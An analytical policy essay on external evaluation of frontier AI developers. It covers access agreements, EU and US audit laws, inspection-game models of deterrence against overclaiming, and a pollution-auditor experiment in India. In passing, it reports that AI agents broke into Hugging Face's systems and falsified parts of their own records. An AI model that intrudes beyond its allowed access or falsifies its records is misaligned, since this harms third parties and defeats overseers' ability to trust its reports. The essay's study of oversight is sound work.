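What a company may redact matters more than whether it has a formal veto. A right to redact non-public information is almost unlimited, because nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. METR's embedded agreement with Anthropic is the strongest in the table because it restricts redactions to a list of categories that both sides agreed on beforehand. Nobody outside the two organisations can yet say how narrow those categories are in practice.

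Critics compared OpenAI's contracts with Altman's promise of employee-like access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. (The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.) Transluce itself writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning.

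OpenAI told NPR the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. thezvi welcomes the agreements, since nobody forced OpenAI to make them, but agrees that they fall short of Altman's pledge. He also noticed that OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention the pledge.

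OpenAI called for editorial independence in September, but two months later it signed a contract that keeps an evaluator's results on some OpenAI models from the public. The company can reasonably say that the six-week project is a pilot, and it intends to agree on a broader assessment with Transluce in early 2027.

### Who chooses the evaluator and who can leave

Evaluators gained a lot through negotiation in a short time. In July, OpenAI planned to give the Hugging Face investigators two days. By the end of November, METR had six people with near-employee access at Anthropic, and OpenAI had agreed to have evaluators on site for months, though no law required either company to do so.

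Several pressures probably helped. The Hugging Face attack had drawn public and government attention, and Amodei's pledge gave Altman an obvious reason to match it. Press coverage may also have helped, although Anthropic's position had reportedly begun to change before Reuters published its story.

Evaluators have some bargaining power because few organisations are respected enough to give a developer a credible endorsement. But the developer can choose whichever of them demands the least.

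The developer that deepened access in October can reduce it the following year. It can decline to renew a contract, approve fewer staff, or delay answering requests until the evaluator runs out of time. A company has the strongest motive to do this when the evaluator is about to report something damaging, so a voluntary arrangement that has worked well with favorable findings hasn't yet been tested in the situation where it is most likely to fail.

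Evaluators can discourage developers from withdrawing by negotiating the right to announce a withdrawal. The silent exit in the Frontier Risk Report would have let a company leave without the public finding out. Transluce, by contrast, has the right to list the requests that OpenAI refused. A contract could go further and let the evaluator say publicly when its access ended, who ended it, and which questions were still open. A developer that intends to keep cooperating would give up very little by agreeing.

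## What laws and standards require developers to open

A developer that gives evaluators access by contract can let the contract expire. A law can prevent the developer from ending access this way only if it requires the developer to provide it. Some laws require a company to publish its safety plans, and others require it to hire an auditor, but neither requirement necessarily gives outsiders a right to examine the model. An auditor with a legal mandate could still receive only documents and be unable to query the model.

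### The European Union's right to examine a model

The European Union has the strongest power to make developers open their models. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI, can evaluate a model when the information a company has supplied is not enough to tell whether the company is complying with the AI Act. The office can also investigate EU-wide risks, especially after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work.

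Article 92 mentions only APIs, source code and "further appropriate technical means and tools". The details are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on August 10. The European Commission can ask for the model's weights, access to the servers that run it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during use. It can ask for everything the company's own employees can access, and for more if the evaluation requires it.

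The regulation also addresses some practical complaints about voluntary testing. The Commission can set a minimum speed and capacity for its connection to the model, so a company could not restrict it to the shared, capped connections that testers described to Axios. The Commission can also order the company to switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators tried.

Each decision sets a deadline for providing access. The company can ask for more time if it gives its reasons before the deadline passes. The regulation doesn't fix how long an evaluation should last.

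Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a company that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2, 2026. In urgent cases, it can also keep a model off the European market before it opens formal proceedings. It can do so only if there is initial evidence that the company has broken the Act and a risk of serious damage, so a refusal alone would probably not be enough.

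On paper, this power goes further than the best voluntary agreement. METR's staff at Anthropic can't see details of the models' architecture, which the Commission could presumably demand along with the source code. But the AI Office needs one of the two legal grounds and has to consult a board of national representatives before it starts, so this is not a routine check before every release. METR and SecureBio can't invoke the power themselves. The experts also have to protect business secrets, so the public might learn less from a compulsory evaluation than from a voluntary one with good publication terms.

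### What the European code asks for before release

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) covers routine testing. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, and other companies have to show it by other means.

Signatories to the code agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their models for serious risks, as well as running their own tests. They also agree to give these evaluators adequate access, information, time and computing power, and not to store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without permission. The access listed in the code includes activations, gradients, token probabilities, reasoning traces, and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

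However, signatories have to provide the items on that list only "as appropriate". The code defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing the risk, so the company and the evaluator are left to argue about what is necessary. The definition allows for best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues matched their three access levels to those three standards because the code doesn't explain what each means in practice. A company that offered only queries and a company that opened its weights could both claim to follow the code.

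The code is more specific about time, giving at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks and most evaluation methods. miclchen quotes AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, as stating that evaluators often need at least that long for "substantially novel systems".

Neither figure is a strict minimum. The code gives its figure as an example and says the right period depends on the risk and on how new the method is. The period also has to cover designing, debugging, running and analysing the tests, so a company could argue that an evaluator who reuses last year's tests needs less time. METR's ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 therefore don't prove that Anthropic broke the code, but a company that gave every evaluator only a week would have trouble defending that choice.

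A signatory doesn't need outside evaluators if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an older one. The older model must have passed the full risk assessment or have been on the market since before the code appeared, and there must be no reason to think the older model is unacceptably risky. The new model may score higher on lightweight benchmarks only if the gains are minor and don't materially raise the risk. The signatory must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm and know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

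This exception suits a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model. It should rarely cover a flagship, which usually scores higher than its predecessors. However, the developer runs the benchmarks itself. The code requires strong elicitation for them, but OpenAI's experiment with ARC-AGI-3 showed how much a poor harness can lower a score even when nobody intends it. A company could therefore exempt a dangerous model by mistake, with no outsider in a position to catch the error.

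A signatory can also proceed without outside evaluators if it searched early for qualified ones, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't appoint any. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. This exception could become a loophole, because a company that offers poor terms is less likely to find an evaluator.

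### American laws on audits and false statements

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 92. The main state laws and the most developed federal bill apply to developers of "frontier" models, which they define as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They differ mostly in whether they require an audit:

| Law or bill | Status | Outside audit | What an auditor can demand | Maximum civil penalty |
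|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Not required | Nothing | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Not required | Nothing | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Every year from 2028 | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | $1 million, then $3 million |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill before the House of Representatives | Every year, plus continuing assessment of the largest developers | Materials, records, staff and systems | $1 million per violation per day for breaching the audit duty |

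California and New York require large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, but a developer can comply by stating that it uses none. Of the three states with such laws, only Illinois requires independent audits, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, concern evaluators. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state. SB 813 would let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models and give developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. Neither bill had made audits of frontier developers compulsory by July 2026, when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine compared state laws.

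The Illinois law covers frontier developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Its auditors assess whether a developer is complying with the law and whether its internal controls are good enough to ensure compliance, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Skadden. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that the auditors are entitled to unredacted copies of the safety documents the developer publishes.

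The right to "materials" may not include a right to use the model. In the text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before the governor signed it, the access clause doesn't mention models, computer systems or interviews with staff. An auditor might argue that checking the company's test results requires rerunning some of the tests, and the company might reply that its records are enough. The auditor probably couldn't take that dispute to court, because Illinois and New York both bar private lawsuits under their laws. The Illinois attorney general enforces that state's law, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the penalties.

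California also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their models' catastrophic risks or how they manage those risks. Large developers can't mislead people about whether they follow their own safety plans either. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable under the circumstances. Illinois adopted nearly the same rule.

This rule applies even where no audit does, but someone still has to find out that a statement was false. METR learned that Anthropic had miscounted its survey of 16 employees only by writing to the company. California gives no outsider a right to an answer to such a letter. (An honest miscount would probably fall under the good-faith exemption anyway.)

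### A federal bill with two kinds of check

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, is more ambitious. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23 with sponsors from both parties. It went to two House committees the same day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further progress as of early September.

The bill would require an annual audit much like the one in Illinois, but auditors would have access to staff and computer systems as well as documents. The requirement would apply to developers that, over three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. Each day of a violation would count separately towards the penalty, so a developer that kept its auditor out for 30 days could owe $30 million. The US attorney general could also ask a court to order the developer to comply.

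Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and more than $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a federally licensed "independent verification organization". An auditor checks whether a company followed its safety plan, while the verifier would have to judge whether the plan and the company's other precautions are good enough, including for models the company uses only internally.

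The verifier would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer therefore couldn't edit the report before an official saw it, which several of the voluntary contracts allow. The bill would also require the report to describe any important limit on the verifier's access. Apollo Research asks for evaluators to have the right to disclose such limits, which it calls "meta-transparency".

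Even this bill leaves the depth of access partly open. A verifier could demand access to what is "reasonably necessary", and the bill's term "systems" presumably includes the models, but the access clause doesn't mention weights, activations or further training. It also sets no minimum testing period. The Commerce Department would have to write minimum requirements for assessments within 180 days, and those rules could settle much of this, for or against deeper access.

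### Standards for what an evaluator may claim

AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. It requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues.

"Sufficient" is almost as vague as the European code's "appropriate", but AEF-1 ties it to the question under test, so queries might be sufficient to check a claim about what a model can do but not one about how the company trained it. A company can ignore AEF-1 without penalty, but evaluators can point to its shared terms when they negotiate. Charnock and colleagues think shared standards would also save the companies time.

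Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tie the confidence an auditor may express to the evidence the auditor has seen.

At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described this level as the peak of current practice and recommended it as a baseline for all frontier AI. SecureBio's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the filters were off but the testers saw only the model's answers, fits roughly at this level.

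AAL-2 requires evaluators to see more non-public information than AAL-1 does, rely less on the company's word, and assess risks across the whole company. The paper that defines AAL-2 recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. METR's eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data and staff seems closer to this level, though nobody has formally graded that work.

An AAL-3 auditor would rely even less on the company's assurances and examine its systems, procedures and risks more fully. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues think neither level is feasible yet. The Hugging Face investigation shows one reason, since the agents had falsified parts of their own records.

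Printing the level would help readers judge clean results, because "We found no evidence of sabotage" is a much weaker statement at AAL-1 than at AAL-2. But a level describes the evidence evaluators had, not how well they searched it, so readers would also need to know how likely the evaluation was to detect a problem if there was one.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, which is a problem for annual audits. Anthropic released Opus 4.6, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 between February and September 2026, so a yearly report on its safety practices could be out of date for most of its models by the time it was published.

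### Security and secrecy

The security risks that make developers limit voluntary access also apply to compulsory access. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who sees token probabilities may be able to work out details of a model's size and architecture. They think companies can manage these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and records of who opened which file.

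The Illinois bill and the FRONTIER Act let developers restrict auditors' note-taking and copying and require them to work on the developer's premises. These restrictions protect secrets, but they can also ruin an audit, because an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to compare a claim in one document with a figure in another. The FRONTIER Act reduces this risk for licensed verifiers by requiring security rules to be "narrowly tailored". The Illinois bill has no such requirement.

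The European Commission can switch off logging only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of an evaluation require. Switching it off stops a company from studying the evaluators' tests, but it also removes records that the company might need to detect a stolen login.

The laws also limit what the public sees. An Illinois developer has to publish its audit report within 30 days, but it can redact trade secrets and anything that would harm security. It has to explain what sort of information it removed and why. The FRONTIER Act has a similar rule and would also have the developer send the government an unredacted copy of any such publication. (The bill seems inconsistent here, because another clause gives officials the audit report only in redacted form.)

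### Scarce auditors and box-ticking

A law can require developers to hire an auditor, but the field of qualified auditors is small, and its most experienced organisations have worked closely with the companies they would audit. When the Commission chooses an expert, it has to consider any contract the expert has had with an AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. By the end of 2026, this will apply to METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. The regulation doesn't automatically exclude them, but a strict reading would leave the Commission with people who have never tested an unreleased model.

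To protect auditors' independence, Illinois bars those with a financial interest in the developer and forbids payments that depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may want the contract renewed. Brundage and colleagues recommend finding other ways to pay auditors. They also propose an oversight body, modelled on the board that supervises accounting firms in the United States, that could withdraw auditors' accreditation. The FRONTIER Act would provide some of this oversight by letting the government revoke the licence of a verifier that approved a model with inadequate protections.

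The objection that audits will become box-ticking applies most strongly to Illinois's law. Each developer writes its own safety plan, and the law mainly requires it to publish the plan, cover certain subjects and do what the plan says. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law. If the plan promises two days of testing for whether a model can help with biological weapons, the auditor only has to confirm that the company tested for two days, even if two days is far too short. A company that sometimes falls short of an ambitious plan could get a worse report than one that always follows a weak plan.

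Such an audit could still catch a company that announced a safeguard and never built it, or that claimed to have run a test it skipped. Someone who only queries the model would often miss both.

The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would avoid this problem by judging whether the precautions are adequate, but that is a much harder job. The bill defines adequate precautions as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. METR couldn't robustly measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, and nobody has a reliable way to turn such measurements into a probability of catastrophe. Verifiers might end up checking only what they can measure, which would again reduce verification to box-ticking.

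### The Hugging Face attack and California's reporting rule

The clearest test of these laws so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. SB 53, which had been in force for half a year, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but Goyal and colleagues note that the attack did not trigger mandatory reporting.

The reason is the narrow definition of an incident. Under Illinois's very similar definition, the theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured as a result. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Deception by a model counts only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't occur in a test designed to provoke deception. An attack by AI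 agents on another company's computers that injures no one can fall outside this definition.

The FRONTIER Act drops the requirement that stolen weights or loss of control cause death or injury. A similar attack would be more likely to count under the bill, but the bill doesn't define "loss of control", and OpenAI could argue that it had stopped the agents in time.

OpenAI disclosed the attack and invited outside investigators, but decided what they could examine. Goyal and colleagues note that the investigators could not query the main model involved. The European Commission's power to demand access to a model might have changed that, but the Commission could not impose fines until the following month. In the United States, until the Illinois audits begin in 2028, a frontier developer can refuse every outside auditor without breaking any of the three state laws, as long as it is truthful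 about refusing.

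## Whether weak checks deter overclaiming

Defenders of limited outside testing argue that even weak checks deter developers from overclaiming, or stating more about a model's safety or ability than the evidence supports. If they are right, an outside evaluator could make a developer more honest without catching it in an error.

### The arithmetic of deterrence

Economists use inspection games to study situations where one side decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to check. Suppose a developer gains G by overclaiming, for example through extra sales. An outside evaluator checks the claim with probability q, and the check exposes a false claim with probability d, the evaluator's detection power. If the claim is exposed, the developer loses L, which covers lost customers, fines and embarrassment.

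On average, the developer then loses q × d × L by overclaiming, so overclaiming leaves it worse off when q × d × L is greater than G.

To illustrate, let G be $10 million and let the evaluator check half of all claims, so q is 0.5:

| Loss if exposed (L) | Detection power (d) | Average cost of overclaiming | Does overclaiming pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 30% | $15 million | No |
| $100 million | 15% | $7.5 million | Yes |
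| $15 million | 30% | $2.25 million | Yes |
| $15 million | 100% | $7.5 million | Yes |

When L is $100 million, the evaluator needs a detection power above 20%. An evaluator that catches only 30% of false claims is therefore enough to deter overclaiming, but one that catches 15% is not.

Suppose the evaluator's contract forbids it to publish its findings. Customers would never hear about the false claim, so L would fall to $15 million, and even a perfect evaluator would not deter the developer from making the claim.

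So the right to publish can matter as much as access to the model. An evaluator might negotiate for deeper access, double its detection power from 30% to 60%, and give up the right to publish in return. With the figures above, the average cost of overclaiming would fall from $15 million to $4.5 million. (The evaluator's private findings could still help a developer that wants to correct its mistakes.)

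Penalties also raise L, but American penalties are small. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would add at most $500,000 to the average cost in this example, so most of the deterrent would have to come from publicity.

The result also depends on whether the developer keeps its gain after the evaluator exposes the claim. In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), a paper on auditing the reasons that AI agents give for their proposals, an agent gains nothing from a false report that an audit exposes. Under that rule, overclaiming is unprofitable when q × d × (G + L) is greater than G. With L at $15 million, an evaluator that caught more than 80% of false claims would deter overclaiming even without publicity. But AI developers can often keep much of the gain after exposure. Epoch AI published its lower score for o3 four months after OpenAI's announcement, too late to undo the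 attention the announcement had received.

Repeated checks help if a false claim stands long enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 data-protection controls and spots a fault in an inspected control 80% of the time. The auditor has a 32% chance of catching a particular fault in one audit and 69% over three annual audits. Claims about AI models rarely last that long, because developers replace the models within months. An evaluator that repeats the same test every year will also keep missing whatever that test can't detect.

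### Evaluators have incentives too

So far q has been fixed, but evaluators decide what to check, and checking costs them money. Say a check costs an evaluator $100,000 and has a 30% chance of detecting a false claim, and exposing a false claim is worth $1 million to the evaluator in reputation and donations. The check is worth the cost only if the claim has at least a one-in-three chance of being false.

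In equilibrium, developers overclaim a third of the time. If they overclaimed less often, the evaluator would stop checking, and they would gain by overclaiming again. If they overclaimed more often, the evaluator would check everything, and overclaiming would no longer benefit them. Doubling L leaves this rate unchanged and only halves how often the evaluator needs to check to keep developers indifferent between honesty and exaggeration.

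*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) calls this the "paradox of penalties" and summarises laboratory tests of it. Higher penalties reduced inspection, as the theory predicts, but offenders also responded to them more than predicted. Penalties therefore probably work better than the theory suggests. The paradox disappears if a law fixes how often evaluators check.

In the model, making checks cheaper should reduce overclaiming if evaluators choose what to check. In the example, an evaluator that paid $50,000 for a check instead of $100,000 would find it worthwhile at a one-in-six chance of a false claim, and developers would overclaim half as often. Free computing power and a developer's help with setting up tests would make checks cheaper.

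### How developers can escape the threat

The threat of a check can't stop a developer from making a false claim it believes. For example, nothing suggests that Anthropic deliberately miscounted its survey of 16 employees. But the threat can make a developer more careful. Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being wrong, and L is $100 million. With a 30% evaluator who checks half of all claims, the developer's average loss from the possible mistake is $1.5 million. The developer could justify spending up to that amount on internal checks that would find the mistake first.

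A developer may also learn what the evaluator will check. An evaluator that tests three of ten subjects very thoroughly has a detection power of 30% for an exaggerated claim about a randomly chosen subject. If the developer knows which three, it can exaggerate about the other seven without being caught by these tests.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that evaluators add "canary" data to their tests, distinctive material that helps them find out later whether a developer trained on the test. This protects a test the evaluator wants to reuse, but the evaluator has to vary unpredictably which subjects it tests to stop the developer from exaggerating about subjects it doesn't test.

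The easiest way for a developer to avoid being checked is to make less specific claims, such as calling its safeguards "robust" instead of saying they block 99% of dangerous requests, which evaluators could test. Brundage and colleagues think this is already part of why outsiders rarely verify specific safety claims. They point out that companies' safety frameworks often set very high thresholds for unacceptable risk, and that claims about how well safeguards work are often vague.

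A rule that punishes only false statements could push developers toward vaguer ones, which are hard to prove false. Evaluators can respond by asking specific questions, as METR did with its assurance checklist. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, which would discourage companies from withholding information.

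### When the developer chooses the checker

If developers choose their evaluators, they can look for ones that are unlikely to detect overclaiming or that won't publish embarrassing results. Evaluators that want repeat business then have a reason to be lenient.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares the present market with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate packages of loans, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Many securities backed by risky mortgages therefore carried top ratings. Investors relied on those ratings and lost heavily when the housing market collapsed.

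AI evaluators depend on developers in the same way, but often for access instead of money. Even METR, which takes no fees for its assessments, needs developers' permission to test unreleased models.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) says that evaluators should avoid payments "or other rewards" that depend on the outcome. An invitation to test the next model is a reward, so a developer that invites back only the evaluators whose reports it likes breaks this rule, even if no money is involved.

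Letting private evaluators compete under government licences would not automatically help. *Both eyes open* (2023) models a market in which AI companies choose among licensed private regulators and the government sets the regulators' incentives. The government would need to set these carefully. If it paid regulators only for violations they caught, for example, they would earn nothing once companies behaved well and would have little reason to keep looking. According to Kalkar and colleagues, California passed SB 813 in September 2026 without requiring developers to use a state-approved verifier. A developer that wants one can still choose the verifier it prefers.

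### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on what happens when companies stop choosing their own auditors comes from factories in India. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, a heavily industrialised state.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit an audit every year. Each plant hired and paid a private firm, which visited in three seasons to measure air and water pollution. The rules looked strict, since auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for false reports, and the regulator could close a plant that polluted too much.

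Plants were buying favourable reports. They paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees. At such prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. Duflo and colleagues left 240 plants under the old system and made four changes for the other 233, chosen at random:

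- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' measurements on unannounced visits.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Duflo and colleagues also had the colleges repeat measurements at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors there had reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, low enough for a plant to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

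The changes cut these false readings by about 80%. Some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the drop wasn't due to better auditors. These firms apparently already knew how to do an accurate audit.

About six months after the last audit visits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of that difference. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

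Nearly all the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The inspection game explains this well. Honest audits raised the chance of exposure for every plant, but the regulator saved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters. When its own inspectors found readings more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. Plants slightly over the limit were unlikely to face these penalties, so they didn't clean up.

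Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests the pay helped, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have started to collude with the auditors.

Roughly 30% of the plants in each group didn't submit a report in a given year, despite the threat of closure. Under the old system, the dirtiest plants seem to have been especially likely to fail to submit one. Developers that make vague safety claims may be doing something similar.

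### What carries over to AI

The central lesson probably carries over to AI evaluation. Auditors' honesty depended on who chose them, who paid them and whether anyone checked their work. Technical skill and strict rules on paper were not enough. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors, but they think the conflict of interest exists in every market for outside audits.

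The changes would be harder to copy in AI, which has only a few dozen evaluators worldwide, of which perhaps two or three can assess a particular risk. Duflo and colleagues had 42 audit firms in the first year. Random assignment among so few evaluators would often select the one the developer would have picked, but it would still stop the developer from dismissing an evaluator over a bad report. Assignments would also need to last longer than a year, because an evaluator takes time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest the same for financial auditors.

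Central payment would help where developers pay evaluators, as Anthropic pays Faculty. It would do little for METR, which depends on developers for access. To give METR the independence that the auditors in Gujarat gained, someone other than the developer would have to decide whether METR gets access and when that access ends, which probably requires a law.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a system close to the one in Gujarat. AI companies would have to pay fees into a fund, and a separate administrator would choose, assign and pay the evaluators. Neither the companies nor the evaluators would govern the fund. It would keep a reserve to pay for repeat tests, which the original evaluator couldn't veto. The funding arrangement isn't especially radical, because drug companies in the United States have paid fees towards the government's review of their medicines since 1992.

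Brundage and colleagues think insurers could pay instead, since an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. They don't recommend any one payment model because there is little evidence on the alternatives.

Repeat measurements would be the hardest part to copy in AI evaluation. A college can check an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney again. Evaluators can similarly recheck a benchmark score or a sample of graded answers, but not a judgement that the risk of sabotage is "very low", because nobody has an instrument that measures the true risk.

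Regulators could instead test the evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues suggest mixing simulated cases into evaluators' routine work without telling them which cases are real. The simulated cases could be models with planted flaws, and evaluators could be paid based on how accurately they assess them.

Gujarat's regulator could also close a factory. An honest evaluation of an AI model may have much less effect if no authority acts on it and customers don't care.

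### False assurance

Critics argue that weak checks can leave the public worse off than no checks.

Readers may take a clean report to mean that a product is safe, even if the evaluator had little chance of finding a problem. Regulators may accept the report instead of investigating. Developers can point to the existing check when someone proposes a stronger one. Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu call this **audit-washing** in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022). They write that a bad audit is at best meaningless and at worst "excuses harms that the audits claim to mitigate".

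The choice of test can produce this result without anyone lying. ICLR Blogposts' *Fairness Audits as Theater* points out that there are dozens of ways to measure whether an algorithm is fair, many of them mathematically incompatible. An audit firm that answers to its client can choose one that the client will pass. The published number would be correct but would mislead readers who didn't know about the other measures.

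Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that current approaches to auditing AI are insufficient and potentially "actively harmful". They think external audits are better than internal ones but need credible standards, and that industry-led audits undermine other efforts.

Audit-washing can also weaken deterrence, an effect the basic inspection game leaves out. In the earlier example, an evaluator with a detection power of 30% made overclaiming unprofitable when L was $100 million. Suppose a clean report makes the exaggerated claim more convincing and adds $20 million to its value. There is a 35% chance that the evaluator checks the claim and misses the problem (0.5 × 0.7). This raises the developer's average gain from $10 million to $17 million, while its average loss is still $15 million, so overclaiming is profitable again.

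An evaluator with a detection power of 90% would not have this problem. The chance of an undeserved clean report would be only 5%, so the average gain would be $11 million against an average loss of $45 million. Weak evaluators therefore have more reason than strong ones to stop developers from advertising clean results as proof of safety.

Evaluators themselves often warn against reading too much into their checks. METR wrote that its Frontier Risk Report pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". It has also tried to correct the impression that it officially oversees every leading developer and would raise the alarm about anything serious. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that test results are informative about a model outside the test settings.

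Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs commented on METR's six-person team at Anthropic in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He said that in his experience two security auditors make real findings in the areas they reach, and the rest is "sampling error dressed up as assurance". He still preferred having the team to not having it.

False assurance does more harm when people believe the reports. Investors believed the credit ratings, and the damage was enormous. In Gujarat, the regulator knew that the audits were unreliable and barely read them. It also kept sending its own inspectors, who visited nearly 80% of the plants in the year before the experiment. The worthless audits wasted money, but they hadn't displaced the government's inspections.

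AI may be more like the credit ratings, because few customers or legislators can judge a technical evaluation. Voluntary checks may have replaced compulsory ones in the case of the White House accord, which NPR reports signalled no government regulation for now. Kalkar and colleagues worry that this kind of self-regulation will devalue independent verification. But the administration might have declined to regulate even without the accord, so the case doesn't show that voluntary checks prevented regulation.

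The critics' case is strongest against checks that end in a certificate or a pass mark, and weaker when the evaluator publishes what it tested, what it found and what it couldn't see. Readers can still misunderstand such a report, but a developer will find it harder to use as an endorsement. Legislators can also see from the report where outsiders lack access, which can support the case for stronger checks.

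### What has happened at AI companies

AI developers have changed their claims after outside checks. Anthropic, for example, revised parts of its pilot risk report after METR asked questions about it. LMArena also closed the loophole that Meta had used. These changes are evidence of correction rather than deterrence, because there would have been nothing to correct if the prospect of a check had deterred the developers. They are nonetheless often cited as evidence of deterrence.

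Successful deterrence is much harder to see, because the exaggerated claims are never made. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 came from a different harness. It may have done so because it expected ARC Prize to publish its own results, or equally because its staff wanted to be accurate or its lawyers insisted.

The same case suggests a limit to deterrence. OpenAI made the mismatched comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol even though someone was almost certain to notice the mismatch once ARC Prize published its own results. Perhaps OpenAI considered the footnote sufficient and didn't think it was overclaiming. Otherwise, the most likely explanation is that L was small, because most of OpenAI's customers would never read a correction. Deeper access for ARC Prize would not have changed that.

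An experiment like the one in Gujarat could provide better evidence. Several developers would each give an independent body a list of specific claims before a release. The body would pick half at random and tell the developer that outsiders would check them. Afterwards, evaluators would check both halves. If the developers corrected or withdrew more of the false claims in the half they expected outsiders to check, that would be good evidence of deterrence.

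This would take a lot of claims. Suppose 20% of the claims in the unannounced half were exaggerated, compared with 10% in the other half. With 100 claims in each half, the difference would be about twice its standard error, which is just enough to be suggestive. Five developers with ten claims per release would need four releases each to supply 200 claims.

The experiment would also get harder to repeat, since developers would learn that evaluators check everything in the end. Duflo and colleagues saw tentative signs of this in Gujarat. After the colleges made a surprise visit to one of an auditor's plants under the old system, that auditor's reports on plants under that system became more accurate. A similar change among developers would spoil the comparison, but it would also be a sign that the checks were working.

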